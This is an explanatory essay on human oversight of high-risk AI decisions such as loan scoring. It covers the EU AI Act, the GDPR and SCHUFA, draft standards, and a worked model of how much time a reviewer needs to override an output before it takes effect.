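# Human oversight of high-risk AI decisions while they can still be changed

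## What overseeing a live AI decision involves

Human oversight of an AI system means that at least one person supervises it and can change what it does or what happens as a result. Lenders use AI systems to score loan applicants, hospitals use them to flag scans, and employers use them to rank job candidates. There is usually a delay, which may be seconds or days, between when a system produces a result and when that result affects the applicant, patient or candidate. A person who steps in during the delay can still prevent a mistake that could, at best, only be repaired later.

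Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) define the term in roughly this way in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) are stricter in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework that grew out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and others. They treat oversight as a deliberate activity, so an organisation has to assign it to someone and train them for it. They judge it by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so having a person present is not enough.

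The *decision window* is the time between an AI output and the moment after which nobody can prevent or fully undo its effect. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions), calls much the same interval a "critical window" and says oversight can matter most during it.

### One loan application

In a hypothetical example, a lender's AI system scores 600 applications an hour for 10 hours a day, producing 6,000 outputs. Of these, 2%, or 120 a day, are wrong, meaning that an expert with the full file would change them. If the expert would also have approved a loan that later goes unpaid, the approval is not a wrong output. Applicants learn the result 30 minutes after the system produces the output.

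So a wrong output appears every five minutes on average. Once the day is under way, about 300 applications at any moment have been scored but the applicants have not yet heard the result, and about six of those scores are wrong. For present purposes, the window for changing a decision closes when the applicant gets the message. The lender could write again the next day, but by then a refused applicant may have signed for a more expensive loan elsewhere, which a second letter would not undo.

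A loan applicant started her job last April, and the system has read her nine months' pay as a full year's, which puts her income a quarter too low. At 10:00 it produces its output, a refusal. Software attaches a *review signal*, a mark that flags this one decision for a person to check and gives the reason. Here, the reason is that her payslip and her stated salary disagree. The case then goes to a *reviewer*, a named person with the authority to change the decision. The reviewer notices her start date, works out her true salary and replaces the refusal with an approval. Replacing the output in this way is an *override*. At 10:30 the decision takes effect, and the applicant hears that she has the loan.

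Each of these steps can fail separately. The software may attach no signal, the case may sit in a queue, the reviewer may glance at the score and agree with it, or the override may never reach the program that sends the messages. If nobody has acted by 10:30, the *default on expiry*, which the lender chose beforehand, determines whether the refusal goes out or the case waits.

### High-risk systems and the firms behind them

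The EU AI Act classifies the lender's system as *high-risk*, which means it is legal but subject to special requirements, including human oversight under Article 14. The high-risk class covers some AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, and certain uses of AI in eight areas. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list these areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. For example, according to the Commission's *Essential Services* page, a score that supports a decision on consumer credit or a mortgage is high-risk, but a tool that only handles complaints about loan decisions is not.

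The lender's system remains high-risk even if the lender hires a reviewer. The draft guidelines classify a system by its purpose, and human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's task is narrow or preparatory, or only improves work a person has already done. The duties for this group apply from 2 December 2027, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment behind this date took effect in July 2026.

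The Act divides those duties between the *provider* and the *deployer*, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority for professional purposes. If a software company sells the scoring system to the lender, the company is the provider and the lender is the deployer. A lender that built the system and ran it under its own name would be both.

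### In the loop and on the loop

"Human in the loop" is the usual phrase for this kind of oversight, but people use it to mean different things. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to at least three sources. In aviation, the human has to prevent unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the human authorises an attack. In machine learning, the human's labels and corrections help train the model. A common convention, set out in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), is clearer. A person *in the loop* approves each decision, a person *on the loop* monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a person *over the loop* sets objectives and reviews aggregate results.

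Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, think that having a person in the loop differs in kind from having one on the loop, because the person plays a different causal role. If a person in the loop does nothing, the process produces no effective decision. With a person on the loop, the process runs to its end by default, but the person can stop it or change the result. Baum and Laux point to a well-known scale of automation levels, where a computer that acts "if the human approves" sits one step below a computer that gives the human a limited time to veto. On the scale, this is one more increment of machine authority, but on their account this step changes the human's role altogether.

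The lender could choose either approach. If it required an employee to approve every result, at 600 results an hour, one employee would have six seconds for each, and ten employees would still have only a minute for each. If they approved every result without reading it, they would be right in 5,880 cases out of 6,000, but all 120 wrong results would go through with human approval.

Baum and Laux have this case in mind when they argue that a required approver who rubber-stamps decisions is not an overseer. They define an overseer as someone who has been systematically prepared, consciously monitors the process, and can intervene to substantially reduce the risks the AI creates. A person monitoring the process can let 5,880 applications through without intervening and still meet that definition, provided they would have stopped a bad one. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026)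 also holds that an approval step people complete as a matter of routine provides no oversight.

Part of this is true by definition, since Baum and Laux place the overseer outside the decision process. They would say that a conscientious approver who reads every file is both part of the process and a check on it, and that by taking part she may lose the critical distance she needs to check it. Their remedies are an independent overseer elsewhere in the organisation, or a design that shows when her judgement disagrees with an outside benchmark. These seem sensible, but they also suggest that the argument depends mostly on the overseer's preparation and real power to intervene, and little on her position. Baum and Laux note that monitors have difficulties too, since they must stay vigilant without the engagement that comes from doing the work. They also cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge,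 whose 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation" showed that automating a task can make the remaining human part harder.

The two arrangements can also coexist. Whether a reviewer is a gate or a switch for flagged cases depends on what happens when the time for review runs out. The reviewer is a gate if the lender holds every flagged case until the reviewer signs it off, but a switch if flagged refusals go out at 10:30 without waiting for sign-off, even though the reviewer does the same work.

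Approvers and monitors are both prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it enough. Experiments have found it even in experienced radiologists. Sterz and colleagues point out that the bias is especially likely when a system is reliable, because it is then rational for people to turn their attention to something else, so laziness is a poor explanation. They add that a long run without bad consequences can lead to what psychologists call "learned carelessness". The lender's system is right 49 times out of 50, which makes this kind of carelessness easy to learn.

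### Four conditions for effective oversight

Overseeing an AI decision takes more than a job title and an "approve" button. Sterz and colleagues start from the purpose of oversight, which is mainly to reduce risk, and identify four conditions a person must meet to do that. They consider a person effective if and only if she meets all four.

First, she needs the power to intervene, which Sterz and colleagues call *causal power*. Some action open to her must make a real difference to the system or its effects. How much power she needs depends on the system. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that recommends university applicants, it may be enough that the person can disregard the recommendation and report the problem. Sterz and colleagues rule out "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores interventions by default. An override would be a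 pseudo-option if it corrected the lender's database but the original refusal still went out at 10:30. She can also lack causal power because she has only a split second to override the decision.

She also needs access to the relevant information, or *epistemic access*. She only has to know enough to see that there is a risk and which action would reduce it. If she sees only a low score and the word "refuse", she will never discover the nine months' pay. She needs the applicant's file. Sterz and colleagues observe that the AI Act's list of what overseers must be able to do includes interpreting the system's output but not its input, which is where this error is.

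The third condition has two versions. Sterz and colleagues call it *self-control*, meaning that the person can decide on any available course of action and follow it through. Severe lack of sleep can prevent this, as can a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. The EDPS, restating the four conditions, calls it *agency* in a more institutional sense, meaning that the operator can override the system when appropriate and does not hold back for fear of the consequences. A tired reviewer needs a break, but if a manager counts overrides against a reviewer, the management has to change. "Agency" is the more useful term here because it covers both problems.

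The last requirement is *fitting intentions*. The overseer has to want to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone else's interests. Malice would disqualify her, but conflicts of interest are probably more common. Sterz and colleagues describe a human-resources manager who has to correct unfairness in a hiring system but also invite only the strongest candidates. These duties conflict because correcting the unfairness means inviting people who look weaker on paper. Sterz and colleagues also suggest that having to file a report after each override could lead people to leave errors alone.

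Meeting one condition does not make up for missing another. Even the best-informed reviewer corrects nothing if her override does not work. But the scheme is conceptual and relies heavily on words like "sufficient" and "fitting". Sterz and colleagues say that this vagueness is intentional, that effectiveness comes in degrees, and that they leave open how much of it a given setting requires. The four conditions are therefore useful for finding out why a review failed, but they can't be used to predict how many of the lender's 120 wrong outputs a reviewer would catch.

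Time is not one of the four either, although Sterz and colleagues list time pressure among the things that can undermine them. Crick (2026) gives time a more central role in *Human rights in the loop*, which comments on a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. The committee held that the mere presence of a human in the loop is not enough. Crick adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on her own judgement within the time available. The reviewer at the lender must therefore be able to act before 10:30.

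### Single decisions, patterns and rules

A reviewer who corrects one applicant's decision does not help the next person whose nine months' pay the system misreads. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into at least three layers. *Real-time oversight* means halting, changing or overriding single outputs before they do harm. *Systemic oversight* means reviewing many decisions together, often over days or weeks, which leads to changes such as retraining the model or reorganising the work around it. *Compliance oversight* means enforcing legal and contractual obligations. People in every layer follow the same cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening, and they pass one another problems they cannot solve alone.

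Baum and Laux offer a better criterion than clock time for deciding which layer a review belongs to, namely whether someone can intervene before the individual output takes effect. Timing is a poor guide because Gaube and colleagues describe compliance oversight, too, as monitoring in real time, yet in their example a hospital compliance officer uses patient reports to order the retraining of a model, which would take much longer than a few minutes. If the lender held all its results overnight and checked them in the morning before release, that would still be oversight of live decisions. A check five minutes after the applicant has read her refusal can improve future decisions but comes too late for hers. Baum and Laux add an even earlier form of control, in which people set limits before the system runs and revise them with experience. The lender might, for instance, bar the system from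 issuing any refusal where the documents conflict.

The lender needs more than one layer because each shows something that the others miss. It produces 600 wrong outputs over five working days. If many of them come from the same misreading of part-year pay, several reviewers will each see a few odd cases. An analyst with the whole week's data could see the pattern and have the fault repaired, but by then the affected applicants will have received their letters.

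Gaube and colleagues work through a hiring example with a clear division of labour. An AI system transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100 per cent. Poor audio causes transcription errors, which are worse for applicants whose first language is not English and may lower their scores. The hiring manager gets a warning about audio quality and transcription errors for each applicant, and can ignore the score and assess the person independently. A technician monitors whether scores shift between groups of applicants over time. Compliance officers judge whether a reported problem concerns fairness, and both they and the technician can stop the scoring module. When the team wrote this down, they noticed that each of the two formally designated overseers could leave the problem to the other, a risk they might otherwise have overlooked.

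## What the law requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to build a system that people can oversee, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign people to oversee it. Neither article applies to the lender yet. Data protection law already does, and its own test depends on whether a person had a real part in the decision.

### Article 14: a system people can oversee

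The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the article's five paragraphs in their current form. The first requires providers to design a high-risk system, including its user interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The Act never defines "effectively". But if the scoring software showed the lender's reviewer only a number and the word "refuse", its provider would have trouble arguing that even a good reviewer could effectively oversee it.

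Under paragraph 2, oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in normal use and under any misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. It matters in particular for risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. The natural reading is that having a reviewer does not excuse the provider from fixing a known fault. If the software company knows that its system misreads part-year pay, it should fix that rather than rely on the lender's staff to spot each case.

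Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In a lending system, a built-in measure could be a screen that shows the payslip next to the score, and the lender could carry out a rule that a senior colleague looks at every refusal of a large loan. The provider must identify all of these measures before it sells the system or puts it into service.

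A deployer can also become a provider without meaning to. The European Commission notes in its draft classification guidelines that this happens when a firm puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A lender that bought the scoring software and rebranded it could therefore take on the Article 14 duties in addition to its duties as a deployer.

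Paragraph 4 lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice when something is wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
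- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

At the lender, the reviewer would need to know that the system is less reliable for applicants who changed jobs during the year, and whether a score of 540 is just below the cutoff or far below it. The last two abilities differ in scale. An override changes one applicant's result, but stopping the system for an hour leaves 600 applications without a score, so the stop button only makes sense for a fault that affects many people at once.

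The provider only has to *enable* people to do the things on this list, so a system can meet the requirement even if the people using it do none of them. The point on automation bias is especially weak because it only covers awareness of a "possible tendency" to over-rely on the output, and a reviewer can be aware of that tendency and still over-rely. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, lists "prevention of automation bias" among the things that human oversight must ensure, which is a better goal but goes beyond the text of the law.

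None of the five points requires the system to show a reviewer which case to look at. The Act comes closest in *Recital 73* of its preamble, according to which high-risk systems should, as appropriate, include mechanisms that help the overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene". A review signal is one such mechanism, but recitals only help to interpret the Act's articles and create no duties of their own.

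### Two people for a biometric match

Paragraph 5 is much stricter, but it covers only remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares the faces of passers-by with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The reason given in *Recital 73* is that an incorrect match can have serious consequences for a person. Keeping the two checks independent depends on how they are designed.

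This is the only place where Article 14 determines what happens when the time for review runs out. If nobody confirms the match, the deployer cannot act on it, however long the case has been waiting. The lender is under no such rule and may decide to let a refusal go out at 10:30 without review.

The two-person rule has a wide exception for systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, but only where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. People may therefore lose the second check where they need it most, since a false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

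### Article 26: the people and the duty to suspend

The deployer must first follow the provider's instructions for use. Paragraph 2 of the article, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, then requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Authority" and "support" are the main terms that make this more than a training requirement. A junior employee who has taken the course but needs her manager's permission to change a refusal lacks the necessary authority. An employee who has full authority but far more cases than she can read arguably lacks the necessary support.

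These duties leave the deployer free to organise its own staff and resources when it carries out the provider's measures. The lender can decide how many reviewers to hire, where they sit and what else they do.

The 2026 amendments loosened a general training duty but kept a stricter one for overseers. The Act used to require all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate in AI. According to recital 8 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they should now only take measures to support that literacy. The lender may have some freedom in deciding what its sales team learns about AI, but its reviewers must still have the training they need.

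Article 26 also requires the deployer to monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act, without undue delay. After a serious incident, the deployer must immediately tell the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

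One misread salary would probably not oblige the lender to switch the system off. The case for doing so would be much stronger if an analyst found that the system misreads every part-year payslip, because the affected applicants cannot avoid the error. The Act does not specify how many wrong refusals would require a shutdown, so the lender needs to make someone responsible for deciding.

A financial institution subject to EU rules on internal governance fulfills the monitoring duty by complying with those rules. The wording mentions only monitoring, so on a plain reading the institution must still assign competent people to oversight and suspend a system that presents a risk.

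A deployer that controls the input data must also ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A deployer must keep the system's logs and tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. The loan applicant would therefore know that an AI system had scored her, which might prompt her to ask about the nine months' pay.

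### No response time, review rate or detection rate

The Act sets no deadline for reviewers to respond, no minimum share of outputs that people must review and no minimum share of errors that they must catch. The lender could send reviewers six of its 6,000 daily applications or all of them, and they could correct five of the day's 120 wrong outputs or 115, without breaching a numerical requirement. A supervisory authority could argue that correcting only five is not "effective" oversight, but it would have to rely on the Act's general wording.

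*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) shows how hard it is to fill the gap with a checklist. Article 14 can be translated into questions for an auditor, but there is no obvious limit to how detailed they should be. They could cover the skills an overseer needs, for example, or the longest time anyone may spend on oversight without a break. It is also unclear how often someone should repeat the assessment, or whether evidence of non-compliance should trigger a new one. A larger concern in the paper is that a firm could complete the checklist without reducing the risks much, so it also discusses empirical tests.

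The article is vague for good reason. It governs loan scoring, exam marking and AI in medical devices, and a response time that suits one would be wrong for another. But vague law is hard to plan for. The EU usually solves this by keeping the law general and having standards bodies write the technical detail, but these standards are late.

### When the duties apply

The duties do not apply yet, partly because the standards are late. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk areas, which includes credit scoring, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending law of July 2026, postponed both dates. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products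 covered by Annex I. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

Recital 2 of the amending regulation attributes the postponement to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment procedures, which together made compliance more burdensome than expected. Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry, reports that the Commission originally proposed to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. The final law sets fixed dates instead, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* by the law firm White & Case. If the standards are late again, the duties will start without them unless legislators postpone the rules again.

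Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes, so that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". Her description of the Omnibus is accurate for human oversight, because the wording of Article 14 has not changed.

The amended Article 111 may matter more to the lender than the sixteen-month delay. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the article, under which the Act's high-risk rules cover an older system only if its design changes significantly after the rules start to apply. If the lender puts its scoring system into service in November 2027 and does not change the design, Articles 14 and 26 may never apply to it. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not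 the design changes.

This encourages the lender to buy early and change little, which is bad when the system has a known weakness. It is debatable whether correcting the part-year pay error would count as a significant change in design. A small repair to how the software reads payslips probably would not, but replacing the scoring model might.

### The draft standard on human oversight

The standard that should detail Article 14's requirements is prEN 18229-3, where "pr" marks a draft. It comes from a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations. Using it would be voluntary, but once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, products that follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, as iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026) explains for a companion document. An authority that disagreed would have to rebut that presumption.

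Human oversight was part of a larger draft that also covered logging and transparency. The committee has since split that draft into three parts. The draft of the third part came out on 7 August 2026 and its public enquiry ran until 7 October, according to the German standards institute DIN's page for it, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists the third part as still under development.

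Its table of contents, which DIN publishes, includes several topics that the Act leaves out. One clause is titled "Reaction timeframe", and others cover the technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention, overload and conflict, and testing for automation bias. Article 14 requires providers to enable people to "remain aware" of that bias, so a clause on testing for it suggests that the committee wants providers to do more than include a warning in the manual.

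The draft is unlikely to give the lender a specific number of minutes. Its clause on the reaction timeframe takes up less than a page, and *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, from the British standards body BSI, describes a document that is not specific to any sector. A single time limit for every sector would make little sense. The provider will probably have to work out a timeframe from the risks of its own system, especially since the clause belongs to the part on risk management. BSI also describes the main audience as organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A lender that only uses a purchased system would get most of its instructions from the provider's manual.

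The draft also groups oversight measures into three categories, and the lender could use all of them. An employee watching the scores as they come in would be doing *continuous monitoring*. The reviewer who opens a file because of a review signal is doing *alert-triggered intervention*, and the analyst who looks through last week's refusals is doing *retrospective review*.

For the person affected, retrospective review is the worst of these, because it usually happens after the decision window has closed. The infeasibility clause in the final text will therefore matter a great deal, since it will determine when a provider may rely on retrospective review alone. If a provider could declare real-time intervention infeasible only because its customers wanted instant answers, the standard would let deployers remove the time for intervention and then excuse them for not intervening.

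That text may arrive quickly because CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided on an exceptional fast track for AI standards, under which a draft that gets a positive result in the enquiry skips the formal vote. Comments from the enquiry then have to wait for the next version, so the first edition could be published with a serious gap in the overload clause even if a critic had correctly pointed it out. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, the European Ombudsman called for more openness from the organisations that develop these standards.

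The Commission announced the first citation of a standard under the Act on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. That standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, so it gives the lender's supplier no presumption that its oversight design meets the Act's requirements.

### Official guidance from Spain and the Commission

Spain's AI supervisory agency has issued a guideline on Article 14 without waiting for the standard (AESIA, 2025). The guideline came out of a pilot in which companies tried out the Act's requirements. It is not binding, and the December 2025 revision predates the Omnibus.

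AESIA generally recommends a human in the loop for high-risk uses, with a person validating each action, "even if the volume of actions is high". It advises against a human on the loop, because the effect on someone's rights may be hard to reverse. Its examples are an insulin pump, where a doctor validates each proposed dose, and a system for granting social aid, where an official checks each family's amount.

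These examples are easier than the lender's case. AESIA observes that the aid system does not need an immediate answer, so the official can take the files one at a time. At the lender's volume, having a person approve every result would lead to the rubber-stamping that the recommendation is meant to prevent. The guideline defines "on the loop" as intervention after the action. A reviewer who checks flagged applications before 10:30 fits neither of AESIA's categories, because she acts before the result takes effect but does not see every case. The main objection to the on-the-loop approach is that the harm may be difficult to undo. This applies to every wrong refusal that the software fails to flag, but not to the cases she sees in time.

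The most practical suggestion is a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether people notice. In the aid example, the system proposes an amount that does not match the family's income, and the official has to mark the error and give the correct range. AESIA would allow this only in test environments with realistic data, because a deliberate error in live operation could turn into a real one. This restriction is reasonable, but it limits what the test can show, since staff who know they are in a training session may read more carefully than usual.

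AESIA also wants every system to have a mechanism for immediate deactivation and a plan to keep the underlying service running. The lender's plan could include a team that assesses urgent applications by hand. Without a plan, a manager will hesitate to press the stop button, knowing that 600 applications will pile up in the next hour.

Under the Commission's draft classification guidelines, hiring a reviewer does not by itself take the lender's system out of the high-risk class. The draft was open for consultation until 23 June 2026, according to Tech Jack Solutions. Even the final guidelines would not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also plans separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of the firms behind them, which would be a more natural place to explain what "effectively"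 means.

### When a score is already a decision

The lender has to consider human involvement before December 2027 because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

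Despite this right, a company may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. For the applicant with the misread salary, these safeguards help only after she learns of the refusal at 10:30. Article 14 of the AI Act, by contrast, concerns oversight while the system is in use, which includes the half hour before that.

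Under European data protection authorities' guidelines on Article 22, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if an employee merely clicks "confirm" on every refusal. The guidelines require meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Cornelia Kutterer suggests that organisations planning oversight under the AI Act can draw on this older requirement.

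The Court of Justice dealt with a subtler version of the problem in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. A woman refused a loan asked the agency about the data behind her score, and it gave her only general information about its method. SCHUFA argued that it merely supplied scores and that its customers, such as banks, made the decisions.

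The Court disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal. The judges were worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, applicants could not demand an explanation of the score from the agency, and the bank usually would not have one to give.

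SCHUFA concerned two separate organisations, so its effect on the lender depends on who produces the score. If the software company calculates the scores on its own servers and the lender's staff nearly always follow them, the company may be making automated decisions itself. If the lender runs the system in-house, there is no outside agency to hold responsible, and the main question is whether the reviewer's involvement is meaningful. When nobody reviews an application, a refusal is solely automated, and the lender needs one of the exceptions to justify it.

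The Court gave no percentage at which a bank starts to draw "strongly" on a score, and the rate at which reviewers agree with the system would be a poor measure. An excellent reviewer who checked a random sample of the lender's outputs would agree about 98% of the time, and one who never opened a file would agree 100% of the time. The two reviewers differ only on the wrong outputs, so a regulator would learn more from what happened to those than from the agreement rate.

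### The UK and California

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with provisions that have been in force since 5 February 2026. Under these provisions, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The UK now permits more automated decisions than the EU does, as long as the organisation informs people and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

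The US has no general federal rule of this kind, but California's privacy regulator has adopted one of the more precise tests. Its regulations on automated decision-making cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare. They took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the requirements for it. For many lenders, much of their data falls outside the rules because California's privacy law exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers.

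Under the Californian test, a person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Sterz and colleagues found that Article 14's list of abilities leaves out the system's input, and the requirement to analyse other information fills that gap. A reviewer who understood the score but never opened the payslip could have the abilities on the European list, but would not count as involved in California.

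## Working out how long a person has to intervene

Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR sets a number of minutes for review, so the lender has to work one out. It needs to know when each output takes effect and how long its staff need to get a correction through.

### Finding the moment of effect

The lender can find when the decision window closes by tracing the output through every program and person that receives it, and looking for the first effect that nobody can fully undo. Here, that effect is the message at 10:30. The earlier entry in the lender's own database does not count, because staff can change it before 10:30 without the applicant ever knowing.

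An earlier effect is easy to overlook. If the lender's software also sent refusals to a comparison website at 10:10, and the website started showing the applicant more expensive loans, the window would last only ten minutes, even though the message still went out at 10:30.

The lender should judge reversibility from the applicant's side, because it can reverse any refusal in its own records. Most of the harm from a wrong approval comes when the money leaves the lender's account, which may be days after the message, so a carefully worded offer could leave more time to stop the approval. The lender uses 30 minutes for both refusals and approvals, which is the cautious choice.

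It can be hard to establish afterwards whether there was still time to intervene. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (2026), a discussion that Thokozile Phiri started on a European Commission forum, Royce Priem argues that most tools can show that someone overrode an output, but few can show that the action was still reversible at that moment. He thinks the deployer has to record this at the time because nobody can reconstruct it from logs. That seems too strong for the lender, as the times of the override and the message would settle the matter. His point is stronger where the effect has no clear time, as in much of medicine.

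### The time budget

Attaching the review signal, waiting in the queue, reviewing the case and carrying out the override all take time. The window must be at least as long as the sum:

signal time + queue time + review time + time to act

At the lender, the software compares the payslip with the stated salary within seconds, so the signal time is close to zero. The lender allows one minute for an override to reach the program that sends the messages, and ten minutes for the queue, which it can keep to only if enough reviewers are on duty. A review takes six minutes on average, but many take longer, so allowing only six minutes would be far too short.

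If review times follow an exponential distribution, a simple model in which short reviews are common and a few are very long, the share of reviews that last more than *t* minutes is e^(−t/6). That share falls to 5% when *t* is 6 × ln 20, or about 18 minutes, which is the 95th percentile. The total budget is then 10 + 18 + 1 = 29 minutes, within the 30-minute window. For the applicant with the misread salary, a reviewer opens her file by 10:10, decides by 10:28 and has the approval in place by 10:29.

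The budget leaves only one spare minute. If the message program collected its messages at 10:25 to send them at 10:30, the real window would be 25 minutes, and the budget would exceed it by four minutes.

Using the average review time instead of the 95th percentile would give a total of only 17 minutes. If a manager promised applicants an answer in that time, a case that had waited the full ten minutes would have six left for the review, and 37% of such cases would run out of time. With the 30-minute window, the same case has 19 minutes for the review, and about 4% of such cases run out of time. The share falls below 1% if a reviewer opens the case immediately.

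The model also helps with cases that start late. A reviewer who opens a file at 10:20 has nine minutes before she must act and a 78% chance of finishing in that time, so the file is still worth opening. But under an exponential distribution, the time already spent gives no information about the time remaining. A reviewer who has been reading for 15 minutes still needs another six on average, so the belief that she is nearly finished is a poor reason to keep waiting.

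Real review times may not fit this model. It implies that 15% of reviews take less than a minute, which could happen if the discrepancies are trivial or if nobody is reading the files. The lender should replace the 18 minutes with a figure from its own records as soon as it has enough of them. A provider could use the same calculation to put a number on the "reaction timeframe" in the draft European standard.

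### Ten seconds to take the wheel

Regulators of automated driving have set legal time limits for handing control back to the driver. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h without the driver's input, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists. When such a system meets a situation it can't handle, it must issue a "transition demand", a request for the driver to take over. The demand starts with a visual signal and a sound or vibration, and must become more insistent within four seconds.

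The system keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver does not respond, it stops the car with the hazard lights on. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand started before beginning this manoeuvre, unless the vehicle or the system has a severe failure, in which case it may begin at once. After stopping, the car does not move again without manual input.

The regulation also allows for the time the default takes. For an event the system knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before the exit even if the driver never reacts. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the regulation's normal upper target for this manoeuvre, takes another nine seconds and 160 metres. The system therefore has to issue the demand more than half a kilometre before the exit.

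Ten seconds would be of little use to a sleeping driver, so the system must check that she is available before it asks her to take over. It treats her as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. If the resulting warning continues for 15 seconds, the system must issue a transition demand (the request to take over). It must shut off any film on the car's own screen as soon as it makes this request.

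When a collision is imminent, the regulation requires the system itself to brake or swerve instead of relying on the driver. In June 2026, a UN forum went further and approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

### Ten seconds to move the money

The EU's Instant Payments Regulation of 2024 also sets a ten-second limit, but it is a maximum, whereas the driver's is a minimum. An instant transfer in euros must reach the recipient's account within ten seconds of the sender's bank receiving the order. An AI system can check a payment for signs of fraud in that time, but an employee doesn't have time to open the file or phone the customer.

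The bank therefore has to choose between releasing a suspicious payment and refusing it. Refusal is usually easier to undo, because an honest customer can talk to the bank and send the money again, while a fraudster may move released money on within minutes. Refusing the payment extends the time to intervene from ten seconds to as long as the customer is willing to wait. Whenever the system is wrong, however, an honest customer faces a delay, which matters if, for example, a seller won't hand over a car until the money arrives.

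The AI Act's credit-scoring category covers the lender's credit score but excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so the bank's fraud check is not high-risk on that ground. The exclusion makes some practical sense, since nobody could approve each transfer. But the customer whose payment is blocked may need a person to intervene just as much as a refused borrower does.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

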